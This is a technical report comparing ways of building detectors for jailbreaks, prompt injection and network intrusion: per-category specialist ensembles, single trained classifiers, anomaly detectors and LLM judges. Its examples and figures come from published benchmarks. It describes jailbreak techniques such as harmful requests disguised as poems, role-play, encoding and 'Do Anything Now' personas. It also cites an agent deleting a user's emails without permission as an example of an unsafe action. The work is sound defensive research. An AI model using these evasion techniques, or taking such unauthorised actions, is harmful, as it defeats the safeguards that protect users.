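# Detecting unseen classes of attack: one detector per known category or one general detector

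## Detectors, attack categories and unseen attacks

An attack detector is a program that checks the inputs to a computer system, or sometimes its outputs, and identifies which ones to block. Security teams build them for computer networks and, more recently, for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Most teams start by sorting known attacks into categories. They can then train a separate detector for each category or one detector for all of them. They can also ignore the categories and either model normal inputs or prompt a general language model to classify inputs as harmful or harmless. The choice matters most when an attack fits none of the categories.

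Poetry is a recent example. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots often comply with harmful requests written as poems. Suppose a defender lists four categories of attack: role-play, encoded text, misspellings, and orders to ignore earlier instructions. A user then submits a poem whose metaphors add up to a request for help with a weapon. The poem fits none of the four categories. Would one detector per category stop it, or would a single general detector?

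The poem is a jailbreak, a prompt that a user sends to try to get around a model's safety rules. Prompt injection is a wider term for text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the text reaches the model through a retrieved document, an uploaded file or the output of a tool. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) treats jailbreaks as the special case of prompt injection that targets safety rules. Network intrusion, the older problem, means breaking into a computer network or misusing it. The detector works from records of traffic, such as how many connections a machine opened and how much data it sent.

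### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most detectors compute a score, a number meant to be higher for attacks than for harmless inputs. The defender sets a threshold, and the detector flags every input that scores above it. The detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never reduce either.

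Here are invented counts for a test on 1,000 inputs:

| Inputs | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks from categories in the training data | 79 | 11 | 90 |
| Attacks from a category absent from the training data | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Benign inputs | 18 | 882 | 900 |

The detector flags 80 of the 100 attacks and 18 of the 900 benign inputs, so its detection rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 2%. It detects only 10% of attacks in the category it had no examples of, but this is not apparent from the overall detection rate because such attacks make up a small part of the test.

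Real detectors face the same trade-off between the two rates. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) used a group of language models to decide whether chatbots' answers broke a safety standard, and tuned the group to miss few violations. (MLCommons is a consortium that publishes benchmarks for AI systems.) The group flagged 83.6% of the violating answers, but also 37.9% of the acceptable ones.

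Researchers often compare detectors by their AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold first. The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen benign input. If three attacks score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two benign inputs score 0.5 and 0.2, the attack has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. The AUC can fall below 0.5 when a detector systematically scores a group of attacks lower than benign inputs. A detector with a high AUC may still have a poor detection rate at the low false-alarm rate a defender can tolerate.

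### The designs

A specialist ensemble is a set of category specialists, each trained to recognise one attack category or a small group of them, plus a rule that combines their outputs into one verdict. The simplest rule blocks an input if any specialist flags it. None of the defender's four specialists was trained on verse, so the poem gets through unless one of them happens to flag it. The role-play specialist might, since role-play and poetry both use fiction.

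A single trained detector is one classifier that learns to separate all known attacks, pooled together, from benign inputs. It may learn something the known attacks have in common, such as a dangerous request under some disguise, which could help it detect the poem. But it may equally learn the surface features of each category separately, in which case it has no obvious advantage over the ensemble.

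An anomaly detector learns only what normal inputs look like and flags whatever differs from them. Network security has long contrasted this approach with "misuse detection", which looks for signs of known attacks. At a bank's help desk, an anomaly detector would flag an attack written as a poem, but it would also flag a harmless birthday poem. On a chatbot that people regularly use to write poems, the same attack might look normal.

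A general judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to decide whether an input or output is harmful. Its training covered both poetry and weapons, so it can in principle recognize a request about weapons written as a poem. But the poem may fool the judge too, because it was written to fool the same kind of system.

A general judge can also use a category list, without extra training. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the user's side of 91 dialogues in which a jailbreak had worked against a smaller, Italian-trained model. GPT-5 recognised 65.9% of them as jailbreak attempts, and 78.0% once the prompt included a taxonomy of jailbreak techniques. None of the dialogues were benign, so the test doesn't measure false alarms, and part of the gain could come from GPT-5 being more likely to flag any dialogue.

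A dedicated guardrail is a model trained only for safety detection, such as Meta's Llama Guard, the example Giarrusso and colleagues give. Such models are often confused with category specialists because people call them "specialised" too. Llama Guard covers many kinds of harm in one model, so it is a single trained detector. A defender could also prompt a general model to look only for encoded text, which would make it a category specialist but not a dedicated guardrail. If a general model beats Llama Guard in a test, the result therefore bears on whether safety-only training is worthwhile, not on whether to split a detector by category.

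### How new is a new attack?

An unseen attack class is a category with no examples in the training data. If the training data includes role-play prompts, a role-play prompt with a new character belongs to a known category, and a detector that misses it has failed at ordinary generalisation. Researchers usually simulate an unseen class by removing a category from the training data and testing the detector on it.

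Many unseen classes share features with known ones. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that this is normal for jailbreaks. They extracted the tricks, or "skills", from 32 attack papers published over two years and compressed them into a dictionary. They could then describe unseen attacks as combinations of a few earlier skills, and the descriptions improved as the dictionary covered more skills.

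This is good news for anyone who trains on known attacks, but I would put it no higher than that

Published attacks may overlap more than attacks in general do, because people who write attack papers read each other's work. Language models also wrote the descriptions of the skills in terms that people can understand, which need not be the terms a detector uses. A person may notice that a poem and a role-play prompt both present a request as fiction, but that similarity doesn't help a classifier that has learned to recognize role-play prompts by their stock phrases.

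The most novel categories share no features with known ones. For example, a network detector might be trained only on floods, attacks that overwhelm a server with connections, using features that count connections per second. A single well-formed request that exploits a bug in the server's software would barely change those counts, so more training on floods would not help. The detector would need another source of information, such as a model of what normal requests contain or knowledge of what this request would do. Whether two categories share features depends on what the detector measures, so changing the features may also change how novel a category is.

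### Sorting by technique and by harm

Whether an attack belongs to a new category also depends on who drew up the categories. The taxonomy that Maple, Tapwal and colleagues built for MLCommons is "mechanism-first": it sorts single-turn jailbreaks by what the attacker does to the prompt. It has four families:

- **Perturbation** changes the wording and keeps the meaning, for example through misspellings or synonyms.
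- **Encoding Abuse** hides the request in a code, in unusual characters or in a structured format.
- **Overt Carriers** are open attempts in plain language, such as personas and commands to drop the rules.
- **Composition & Ordering** works through the arrangement of the parts, as when an attacker splits a request into fragments or puts a harmless frame around it.

Below these are eight categories and 17 leaves, and each attack belongs to exactly one leaf, chosen by its dominant mechanism. MLCommons has a separate taxonomy of hazards for its AILuminate safety benchmark, with twelve categories of harm such as violent crime, hate, privacy and indiscriminate weapons. The two taxonomies are independent because an attacker can use one technique for many harms, or many techniques for the same harm.

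The poem belongs under indiscriminate weapons in a harm-based list, a category that any defender with such a list is likely to have. It is harder to classify by technique. Verse changes the wording and keeps the meaning, which suggests Perturbation. But the closest fit there, "local paraphrase and rewording", covers synonyms and short restructured passages, and a whole poem built on metaphor is hardly local. One could also argue for Composition & Ordering, because the poem is a harmless-looking frame around a harmful core. Whichever category a labeller chooses, a detector trained on misspellings, synonyms and split-up requests has had no verse among its training examples, so the technique is new to it.

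Conversely, an attack can use a known technique for a goal outside the listed hazards. In the exercise behind Giarrusso and colleagues' dataset, students tried to make a model reveal a secret word that its instructions told it to protect. Some used "Do Anything Now", a widely known family of persona prompts that any list of techniques would include, but leaking a secret word matches none of the AILuminate hazards.

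A defender with one detector per harm therefore has a weapons detector that might catch the poem, while a defender with one per technique has nothing designed for it. Many deployed guardrails sort by harm, according to Giarrusso and colleagues. But a familiar harm can go unrecognised in an unfamiliar form. In the MLCommons benchmark, eight openly downloadable models gave unsafe answers to 3.65% of plain requests about indiscriminate weapons, and to 17.85% of the same requests when jailbreaks transformed them. These figures are rough because the automated judges make errors, and they measure the models' own refusals rather than a separate detector.

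Three of the eight models instead gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may be refusing in response to signs of a jailbreak rather than to the harmful content, though they cannot rule out that the models misunderstood the transformed prompts or that the judges erred. If the first explanation is right, the models have in effect learned to recognize categories of attack technique. They would tend to refuse harmless requests formatted like a jailbreak, and there is no particular reason to expect them to refuse a harmful request written as a poem.

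Finer categories also make more attacks count as a new class and fewer as new examples of an old one. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) drew on 932 security studies to build a taxonomy with 507 leaves, compared with 17 in MLCommons' taxonomy, though the larger one covers a wider range of attacks on language models. Of the 507 leaves, 106 come from reasoning about possible threats rather than from attacks in the studies. An attack of that sort would be in the taxonomy but still be an unseen class for any detector, because nobody had examples to train on.

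Taxonomies also classify particular attacks differently. Some attackers use a computer search to find strings of text that trigger unsafe answers. MLCommons puts these triggers under Perturbation. Giarrusso and colleagues put attacks that relied mainly on ready-made triggers in an auxiliary category, outside their taxonomy's seven families of technique. Attacks that combine techniques are even harder to classify. Most dialogues in the Italian dataset carry several technique labels, whereas the MLCommons scheme leaves out prompts in which no single mechanism dominates.

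When an attack fits no leaf, Maple and colleagues tell the maintainers to state what is new about it, search for other attacks that use the same trick, add a provisional branch and then re-sort the whole collection. The maintainers keep the branch only if it explains more than the old tree did. Maple and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a prompt that exploits the limit on how much text a model can take in. MLCommons (2026) plans to review the structure periodically as new jailbreaks appear. A new branch gives the attack a name, but a specialist detector for it still can't be trained until someone has collected enough examples.

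## How a set of category specialists reaches a verdict

To build a specialist ensemble, a defender divides the known attacks into groups, chooses negative examples for each specialist, trains the specialists and picks a rule for combining their outputs. The negative examples and the combining rule have the most effect on the verdict when an attack belongs to none of the groups.

### Dividing the attacks and choosing negative examples

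Teams divide attacks among specialists in different ways. Cornacchia, Zizzo and colleagues (2024), in *MoJE*, built a jailbreak filter with one specialist for each of four datasets: plain harmful requests, prompts from a game about extracting a password, requests ending in a computer-generated string, and jailbreaks people had shared online. Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022), in *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, gave each network attack its own specialist.

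RouteGuard, a guardrail for language models, uses broader groups. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, started from 15 categories of harm and grouped them into five domains, each with its own "expert":

- agent safety, meaning unauthorised actions by AI systems that use tools
- cybersecurity, which also takes in copyright and sensitive information
- physical harm, including self-harm, mental health crises and the abuse of animals or children
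- non-violent misconduct
- social risks such as hate speech, misinformation and sexual content

A specialist's positive examples are the attacks in its own group. Its negatives can be benign inputs alone, as Cornacchia's and Apruzzese's teams used, or benign inputs plus attacks from the other groups, as in RouteGuard. Each RouteGuard expert learns to write the names of the violated categories in its domain, or "none" if the conversation is harmless or all its violations belong to other experts.

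The choice of negatives changes which features are useful to the specialist. Suppose one cue available to a role-play specialist is whether the prompt asks for something dangerous. The cue appears in 90% of role-play attacks, 90% of misspelled attacks and 1% of benign prompts. If all the negatives are benign, the cue is 90 times as common among the positives as among the negatives, and the specialist will rely heavily on it. If half the negatives are benign and half are misspelled attacks, the cue appears in 45.5% of them and is only about twice as common among the positives. The specialist will then rely more on signs of role-play, such as an invented persona.

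If a poem asks for help with a weapon, the specialist trained with benign negatives might flag it, because the request is dangerous. The other specialist was trained on many dangerous requests without a persona, all labeled as negatives, so it has learned to let such requests through. Benign-only negatives therefore look better for detecting unseen attacks, but several specialists will fire on the same attack, which makes their labels less informative. This argument is based on how classifiers work, and none of these three teams tested it by training the same specialists both ways.

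Almost any kind of model can serve as a specialist. Cornacchia and colleagues' specialists count words and feed the counts to a simple statistical classifier. RouteGuard's specialists are copies of Qwen3Guard, a safety model from Alibaba with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), each trained further on one domain. *MAS-Guard* (2026) describes three specialists that need no extra training because they consist of task-specific prompts to Gemma, a general model from Google.

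### Combining the outputs

Let s₁, …, sₖ be the scores, each between 0 and 1, that k specialists give an input x, and let t be the threshold. For a router, let R(x) be the set of specialists it selects, and let Eᵢ(x) be the set of violations that specialist i reports.

| Rule | Flag the input when |
|---|---|
| Any specialist fires | max(s₁, …, sₖ) ≥ t |
| Majority vote | more than k/2 of the scores are at least t |
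| Second classifier | g(s₁, …, sₖ) ≥ t′, where g is a function learned from examples |
| Router, then union | Eᵢ(x) is not empty for at least one i in R(x) |

Flagging an input whenever any specialist flags it is the most sensitive way to combine yes-or-no votes, but each extra specialist can add false alarms. Cornacchia and colleagues use a variant that outputs the highest score if it is at least 0.5, and the average of all the scores otherwise. With the verdict threshold also at 0.5, averaging never changes a verdict, because the average of scores below 0.5 is also below 0.5. It only changes how the system ranks the inputs it doesn't flag, and therefore its AUC.

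Majority voting suits detectors that all do the same job, but each category specialist detects a different kind of attack. Four perfect specialists would still miss a misspelled attack, because only the misspelling specialist should flag it, giving one vote out of four. *TAD* (2022), a study of evasion attacks on network intrusion detectors, predicts that majority voting will do worst for a related reason. Some attacks alter only a few features of the traffic, so most of the detectors receive legitimate-looking data and outvote the few that detect the attack.

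A second classifier takes the specialists' scores and learns how much weight to give each. It can flag an input that raises several scores moderately without pushing any of them over the threshold. But it learns the weights from known attacks, and a new attack may not produce a familiar pattern of scores. *R²-Guard* (2024) replaces the learned weights with a graph of logical rules that link the categories. It also reports adapting to "unseen" safety categories by editing that graph. This is a quick way to update a detector, but it doesn't help with the first attack of a new kind, because someone has to know about a category before they can add it.

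A router saves work by running only the relevant specialists. RouteGuard's is another Qwen3Guard model, with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. Mo and colleagues train it to output the set

R*(x) = {i : V* ∩ Dᵢ ≠ ∅},

where V* is the set of categories that the conversation really violates and Dᵢ is the set of categories in domain i. In words, the router should name every domain that contains a violation. For a safe conversation the correct set is empty. That is the null route, and an input that takes it passes as safe without any expert examining it.

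A router with a null route is itself a single trained detector in front of the specialists, because it has to separate all known attacks from benign inputs. The system's detection rate is the share of attacks that the router sends to an expert, multiplied by the share of those that an expert flags. If the router sends on 90% of attacks and the experts flag 95% of what they receive, the system detects 85.5%. Running every expert on every input, and flagging the input if any expert does, would catch at least as many attacks and raise at least as many false alarms, because a router can only reduce the set of experts that check an input.

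The domains listed in RouteGuard's appendix cover only 14 of the 15 categories, leaving out terrorism and organised crime. This is probably a slip in the write-up. But if the training data had the same gap, the formula would give an empty target to a conversation whose only violation is in that category, and the router would learn to pass it as safe.

A router can use fixed rules instead of being trained. *MAS-Guard* selects specialists with rules based on static conditions and the type of event, such as a user's message or the result of a tool call. An attacker can't avoid these rules by rewording a prompt. But the rules skip cases that the operator has marked as trusted, so an attack that arrives by a trusted path isn't examined.

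### One poem under each rule

The defender in the earlier example has four specialists, which cover role-play, encoded text, misspellings and orders to ignore earlier instructions. The table gives invented scores from these specialists for three poems that ask for help with a weapon. The threshold is 0.5. The second classifier is a very simple one that flags an input when the four scores add up to 0.75 or more.

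| Poem | Role-play | Encoded | Misspelled | Ignore orders | Any fires | Majority | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chemist narrates a story | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.05 | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| A narrator with archaic spelling | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.14 | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| Pure metaphor, no narrator | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The chemist's poem is flagged because it happens to resemble role-play. The archaic poem slightly resembles two categories, which is enough for only the second classifier to flag it. The metaphorical poem resembles none of the specialists' categories, so every rule lets it through. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 would catch it but would also flag a lot of harmless fiction.

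A router adds another way to fail. The system flags the chemist's poem if the router sends it to the role-play specialist. But if the router picks the null route because verse looked harmless in the training data, no specialist runs and the poem passes, even though one would have scored it 0.62.

RouteGuard sorts by type of harm, so all three poems would belong with its physical-harm expert. But the router and the expert would both have to recognise the weapon through the metaphors.

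### RouteGuard against single models

RouteGuard is the most detailed comparison in this report of the two designs on language-model data. For the comparison, Mo and colleagues built GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 conversations from nine existing datasets, about half of them unsafe. Three commercial language models labelled every conversation. If all three agreed on both the safety verdict and the categories, their label was kept. Human annotators decided the labels for the other 12,327 conversations. More than a third of the unsafe conversations violate several categories at once.

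The team set aside two whole sources, Toxic-Chat and OpenAI's moderation dataset, to test on unfamiliar data. They trained on 80% of the rest and tested on the remaining 20%. The single models used for comparison, which include versions of Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard, had the same training data.

Most of the results are F1 scores, calculated as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. A perfect score is 100%. "Unsafe F1" measures the safe-or-unsafe decision. Macro category F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the 15 categories, weighting rare and common categories equally, while micro category F1 is a single score calculated after pooling all the labels. Mo and colleagues calculate both category scores on unsafe conversations only, so wrongly assigning a category to a harmless conversation doesn't lower either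 score.

| Test data | System | Accuracy (safe/unsafe) | Unsafe F1 | Macro category F1 | Micro category F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sources | RouteGuard, 8B router | 89.19 | 91.48 | 70.99 | 72.21 |
| Familiar sources | Qwen3Guard-8B | 88.99 | 91.26 | 70.54 | 71.84 |
| Familiar sources | Qwen3Guard-4B | 89.17 | 91.38 | 69.93 | 71.27 |
| Familiar sources | RouteGuard, 0.6B router | 86.28 | 88.67 | 67.76 | 70.58 |
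| Familiar sources | Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 87.41 | 89.81 | 62.65 | 69.83 |
| Held-out sources | RouteGuard, 8B router | 87.09 | 66.33 | 30.37 | 53.00 |
| Held-out sources | Qwen3Guard-8B | 81.45 | 36.94 | 19.23 | 23.08 |
| Held-out sources | Llama Guard 3 8B | 84.77 | 66.11 | 28.93 | 46.38 |

On familiar sources, the two designs perform almost equally. The best macro category F1 for a single model is 70.54, compared with 70.99 for RouteGuard. On the safe-or-unsafe decision, RouteGuard leads Qwen3Guard-4B by 0.02 percentage points, or about one conversation in a test set of roughly 5,160. The large RouteGuard has about 11 billion parameters counting its five experts, more than any single model in the table. With the smallest router, RouteGuard was better than the smallest single model at naming categories but worse at telling safe from unsafe.

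The results on the held-out sources look much better for RouteGuard, at least compared with Qwen3Guard. The accuracy and F1 scores imply that RouteGuard correctly flagged about 850 of the 6,663 conversations, Qwen3Guard-8B about 360 and Llama Guard 3 about 990. RouteGuard therefore found more than twice as many unsafe conversations as Qwen3Guard, the single model from its own family, and raised only about 110 more false alarms. Compared with Llama Guard, it raised about 300 fewer false alarms and made fewer mistakes overall, but missed more of the unsafe conversations. It is unclear which of the two would do better at the same false-alarm rate, because Mo and colleagues report neither false-alarm rates nor AUCs.

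The extra detections over Qwen3Guard must have come from the router. An expert can only flag what the router sends it, so the router must already have picked out at least those 850 conversations. The 8B router is itself a Qwen3Guard model trained on all the known attacks, but it was trained to choose among five broad domains instead of 15 narrow categories. It is in effect a single detector with coarser labels. The experts supplied the category names and may have removed false alarms.

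When Mo and colleagues kept the same experts but tried four more conventional routers, accuracy on familiar sources fell to between 71% and 80%, which supports this reading.

None of this tests an unseen attack class, because the held-out conversations came from new sources but fall under the same 15 categories. Mo and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that the test doesn't cover rapidly emerging types of threat.

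### Do specialists avoid interference?

The main argument for specialists is that different harms need different rules, and that one model trained on all of them will blur the boundaries. Mo and colleagues call this task interference. Their example is an AI agent that deletes a user's emails without permission, which breaks the rules for agents but may not count as harmful content or as a cyberattack. If interference is a serious problem, each specialist should beat the single model within its own domain. They checked this with macro F1 over the categories in each domain:

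| Domain | Specialist, 0.6B | Single model, 0.6B | Specialist, 8B | Single model, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 94.37 | 80.64 | 93.62 | 83.12 |
| Cybersecurity | 83.68 | 80.62 | 83.66 | 81.37 |
| Physical harm | 78.63 | 73.12 | 80.29 | 78.34 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.53 | 82.58 | 83.31 | 82.80 |
| Social risks | 70.66 | 68.94 | 71.82 | 74.23 |

A dedicated model brings a large gain on agent safety at both sizes, perhaps because records of an agent calling tools look unlike ordinary chats. Results in other domains are mixed. The single model does better on social risks at both 4 and 8 billion parameters, and on non-violent misconduct only at 4 billion. Training one model on everything seems to cause interference in some domains, but in others it does no harm or even helps.

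An ensemble might do well simply because it contains several models. To separate this effect from that of specialization, Mo and colleagues trained five experts that each covered all 15 categories and differed only in their random starting points, plus a router to choose among them. With a 0.6B router, picking two of these generalists gave a slightly higher macro F1 than RouteGuard. With a 4B router, RouteGuard scored higher, at 70.24, while the generalists gained little from the larger router. That makes sense, since a better router helps little when the experts are nearly interchangeable. Dividing the categories therefore helps only if the router is good enough to make use of the division.

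Cornacchia and colleagues found an even smaller difference between the designs. On test data from the same datasets as the training data, their four-specialist ensemble had an AUC of 0.9947, and a single classifier trained on the pooled attacks had 0.9946. The ensemble detected 90.4% of attacks and the single classifier detected 88.0%, but a slightly larger share of the ensemble's flags were false alarms.

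In an older network security experiment, the specialists did better by a clearer margin, but the numbers have problems. Abaimov (2021), in *Towards a Privacy-preserving Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection in Data Distribution Services*, studied a messaging standard that connects industrial devices and robots. The test network consisted of three virtual machines, and the simulated attacks were a flood of messages, a cloned device that broadcast false data, and a malicious subscriber that quietly collected data. The experiment compared a single neural network trained on all three attacks with an ensemble of three networks, each trained on one. The ensemble raised an alarm if any of its networks did.

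The report repeats the comparison with different network addresses removed from the data for privacy. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the report's counts of benign sessions.

| Addresses left in the data | Single network: detection / false alarms | Ensemble: detection / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Source and destination | 99.9% / 0.1% | 100% / 0% |
| Source only | 53.7% / 0.7% | 82.9% / 0% |
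| Destination only | 92.7% / 13.0% | 81.4% / 1.5% |
| Neither | 37.5% / 9.4% | 59.7% / 1.1% |

The scores in the first row are near-perfect mostly because every attack came from one machine. When Abaimov swapped that machine's address with a genuine one, the network labelled the genuine traffic as malicious and the attack as genuine. The last row is a fairer test, and the ensemble leads on both measures there.

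However, the ensemble's reported false alarms don't fit its rule, which is to raise an alarm whenever any specialist does. When the data had no addresses, the specialist for cloned devices alone flagged 312 of 3,482 benign sessions. The ensemble should therefore have flagged at least 312, but the reported total is 40. Until this discrepancy is explained, the result is weak evidence for specialists. It also doesn't show whether they can detect unseen classes, because all three attacks were in the training data.

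### Labels and adding new specialists

A defender can use a category label to decide what to do next. A message about self-harm calls for support, while an attempted cyberattack might call for suspending the account. But a single model can produce labels too. All of RouteGuard's rivals did, and on familiar sources their labels were almost as good as RouteGuard's. On held-out sources RouteGuard's labels were better, with a micro F1 of 53.0 against 46.4 for Llama Guard 3, but its macro F1 of about 30 is still too low to trust the labels for an automatic response.

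An unseen class of attack has no correct label yet. A specialist that flags the chemist's poem will label it as role-play, and a RouteGuard expert can only assign labels from its own domain. The alarm is still useful, but its label might mislead whoever investigates.

Cheap extension is the advantage that holds up best. When a new type of attack appears, the defender trains one new specialist and leaves the others alone. Cornacchia and colleagues showed how much this can help by testing their ensemble on three datasets of harmful prompts that were new to it, before and after adding a specialist for each:

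| Dataset | Detected by the original four specialists | Detected after adding three |
|---|---|---|
| AART | 7.1% | 94.0% |
| AttaQ | 0% | 60.4% |
| XSTest | 0% | 47.3% |

The new specialists also raised the false-alarm rate on XSTest's benign prompts, which deliberately resemble harmful ones, from 0 to 8.6%.

Adding an expert takes more work when there is a router, because the router must be updated to use it. Mo and colleagues simulated this by introducing their five domains one at a time. For each new domain, they trained a new expert, froze the old ones and updated the router on a 20% sample drawn from every domain so far. They trained the single models further on each new domain in turn. The single models got worse at naming categories as domains were added, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, while RouteGuard kept more of its performance.

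The comparison slightly favors RouteGuard because its router saw examples from the old domains again, which is a standard remedy for forgetting, while the single models apparently didn't. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on this sample. Freezing the old experts also has a drawback that they don't measure separately. An expert trained before the new domain was added wasn't trained to answer "none" on examples from it, so it may wrongly assign some of the new attacks to its own domain. Specialists whose only negatives are benign are never trained to reject other attacks, so they are the easiest kind to extend.

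### Attacks that no specialist covers

Until there are examples to train a new specialist on, the defender depends on what the existing ones catch. In Cornacchia and colleagues' test, the specialists caught 7% of one dataset and none of the other two, even though their negative training examples were all benign, which should have favoured them. These specialists count individual words, so they had little chance of recognising a harmful request in new vocabulary. Llama Guard, a single model that processes whole sentences, flagged 78% to 85% of the same prompts.

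Llama Guard is a far larger model with different training data, so that gap doesn't show that single detectors beat specialists. A fair comparison would use the pooled word-count classifier that nearly tied with the ensemble on familiar data, but Cornacchia and colleagues didn't run it on the new datasets. They also report detection at only one threshold. The original ensemble raised no false alarms on the benign prompts in this test, so a lower threshold might have caught more attacks.

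Results on network attacks are less bleak. Apruzzese and colleagues took the specialists from one network and tested them on attacks recorded in others, including some from families that the first network had never recorded. Specialists trained only on botnets, which are groups of infected machines under an attacker's remote control, reached an F1 of just 38% on floods. Specialists from another network, whose training attacks included floods but no botnets, reached 82% on botnets. Those from a third network, also trained without botnets, reached 48% on them. A specialist can evidently catch attacks from a family it never trained on, but it is hard to predict which ones.

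These scores are optimistic, too. For each unfamiliar attack, Apruzzese and colleagues tried every specialist on labelled samples of that attack and reported the result for the best one, in effect giving the ensemble an ideal router. A defender who faces a new attack has no labelled samples to choose with, and would have to run all the specialists and accept the false alarms of each. The experiment also did not test a single general detector on the same data.

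A direct test of the two designs would remove one attack category from the training data, train both the specialists and a single detector on the rest, and compare their detection rates on the missing category at the same false-alarm rate. A limited search found no such test on prompts. The closest is *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025), which holds out one jailbreak category at a time. Performance fell furthest on "ethical appeal", the category least like the others in meaning. But the experiment tested only a single classifier, so it doesn't show whether specialists would have missed more or fewer of those prompts.

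## False alarms and the statistics of unknown attacks

Any detector can reach a 100% detection rate by flagging every input, so a comparison of two designs means little unless both have the same false-alarm rate. Statisticians worked out in the 1930s which test has the highest detection rate at a given false-alarm rate. Constructing that test requires the probability distribution of the attacks. Nobody has that distribution for an unseen attack class, so each design in effect uses a guess in its place.

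### The best test for a known attack

Let p(x) be the density of benign inputs at x, which is roughly how often inputs like x turn up in benign use. Let q(x) be the density of the attack. The likelihood ratio is

L(x) = q(x) / p(x).

If L(x) = 50, inputs like x are 50 times as common among attacks as among benign inputs. Suppose a test flags x when L(x) is above a threshold t, with t set to give the permitted false-alarm rate. *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933) proves that no other test with the same or a lower false-alarm rate detects more of the attack.

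The proof compares the likelihood-ratio test, A, with any rival, B, that has no more false alarms. Inputs on which they agree don't affect the comparison, so the inputs that only B flags have no more total benign probability than those that only A flags. They also have less attack probability per unit of benign probability, because q(x) ≤ t·p(x) for every input that only B flags and q(x) > t·p(x) for every input that only A flags. B therefore can't detect more attacks in total.

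An ordinary classifier estimates this ratio from examples. If it trains on equal numbers of attacks and benign inputs, its ideal score is s(x) = q(x) / (q(x) + p(x)), and L(x) = s(x) / (1 − s(x)). Thresholding the score is then the same as thresholding the ratio, and unequal numbers only multiply the ratio by a constant. So a well-trained category specialist approximates the best possible test for its own category. But the estimate is good only where there are training examples. In a region with neither attacks nor benign inputs, the score is an extrapolation and could be almost anything.

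### What each design uses instead of the unknown density

Suppose there are k known categories with densities q₁, …, qₖ, and category i makes up a share πᵢ of the training attacks. In their ideal forms, the designs differ only in what they put in place of q:

| Design | Replacement for the unknown attack density | Flag the input when |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist ensemble, any specialist fires | The largest of the known densities | max(q₁/p, …, qₖ/p) > t |
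| Single trained detector | The training mixture | (π₁q₁ + … + πₖqₖ)/p > t |
| Anomaly detector | A flat density u, the same everywhere | u/p > t, so p is below a cut-off |

The first two rules are similar. With equal shares, the average of the k ratios is at most the largest ratio and at least 1/k of it. If an input resembles only one category, one ratio dominates the average, and dividing it by k only changes the threshold. The rules disagree mainly on inputs that moderately resemble several categories, like the earlier example of the poem with archaic spelling.

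The table assumes that each specialist's negatives are all benign. If they also include attacks from other categories, the denominator is a mixture of p and the densities of those categories.

The flat density in the last row is easy to overlook, because an anomaly detector appears to make no assumption about attacks. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, made the assumption explicit. They start from a reference distribution μ and measure the density h of normal data relative to it. An input counts as anomalous if h(x) ≤ ρ for a chosen level ρ. They then imagine a classification task in which a fraction s = 1/(1+ρ) of the examples are normal data and the rest are artificial points drawn from μ. The probability that an example at x is normal is

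s·h(x) / (s·h(x) + 1 − s),

which exceeds one half exactly when h(x) > ρ. Finding anomalies is therefore the same problem as separating normal data from attacks distributed like μ.

Steinwart and colleagues point out that many popular methods implicitly take μ to be uniform, but what counts as uniform depends on the units. Suppose benign files range from 1 byte to 1,000,000 bytes and are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. A detector that measures size in log units treats every size in that range as equally normal. One that measures size in bytes treats the largest files as the rarest, and at a 1% false-alarm rate it flags everything above about 871,000 bytes. The benign data are the same in both cases, so whoever chooses the units is also choosing, probably unintentionally, which attacks the detector looks for.

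The classification view lets a defender compare anomaly detectors without real attacks, by testing them on held-out normal data and artificial points. But a good result only means that the detector would work well against attacks that resemble the artificial points.

### A worked example in 20 dimensions

We can calculate all the rates in the following example. Each input consists of 20 measurements. In benign inputs, the measurements are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). There are ten known attacks, and attack i adds 4 to measurement i and leaves the other 19 unchanged. Every system has a total false-alarm rate of 1%.

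The defender then meets two attacks that weren't in the training data. The "spread" attack adds 4/√10, or about 1.26, to each of the first ten measurements. The "new-axis" attack adds 4 to measurement 11, which no known attack affects. Both move the average input as far as a known attack does.

| Detector | Known attack | Spread attack | New-axis attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten axis specialists, any fires | 82% | 29% | 1% |
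| One linear detector on the average direction | 14% | 95% | 1% |
| Distance from the centre | 41% | 41% | 41% |

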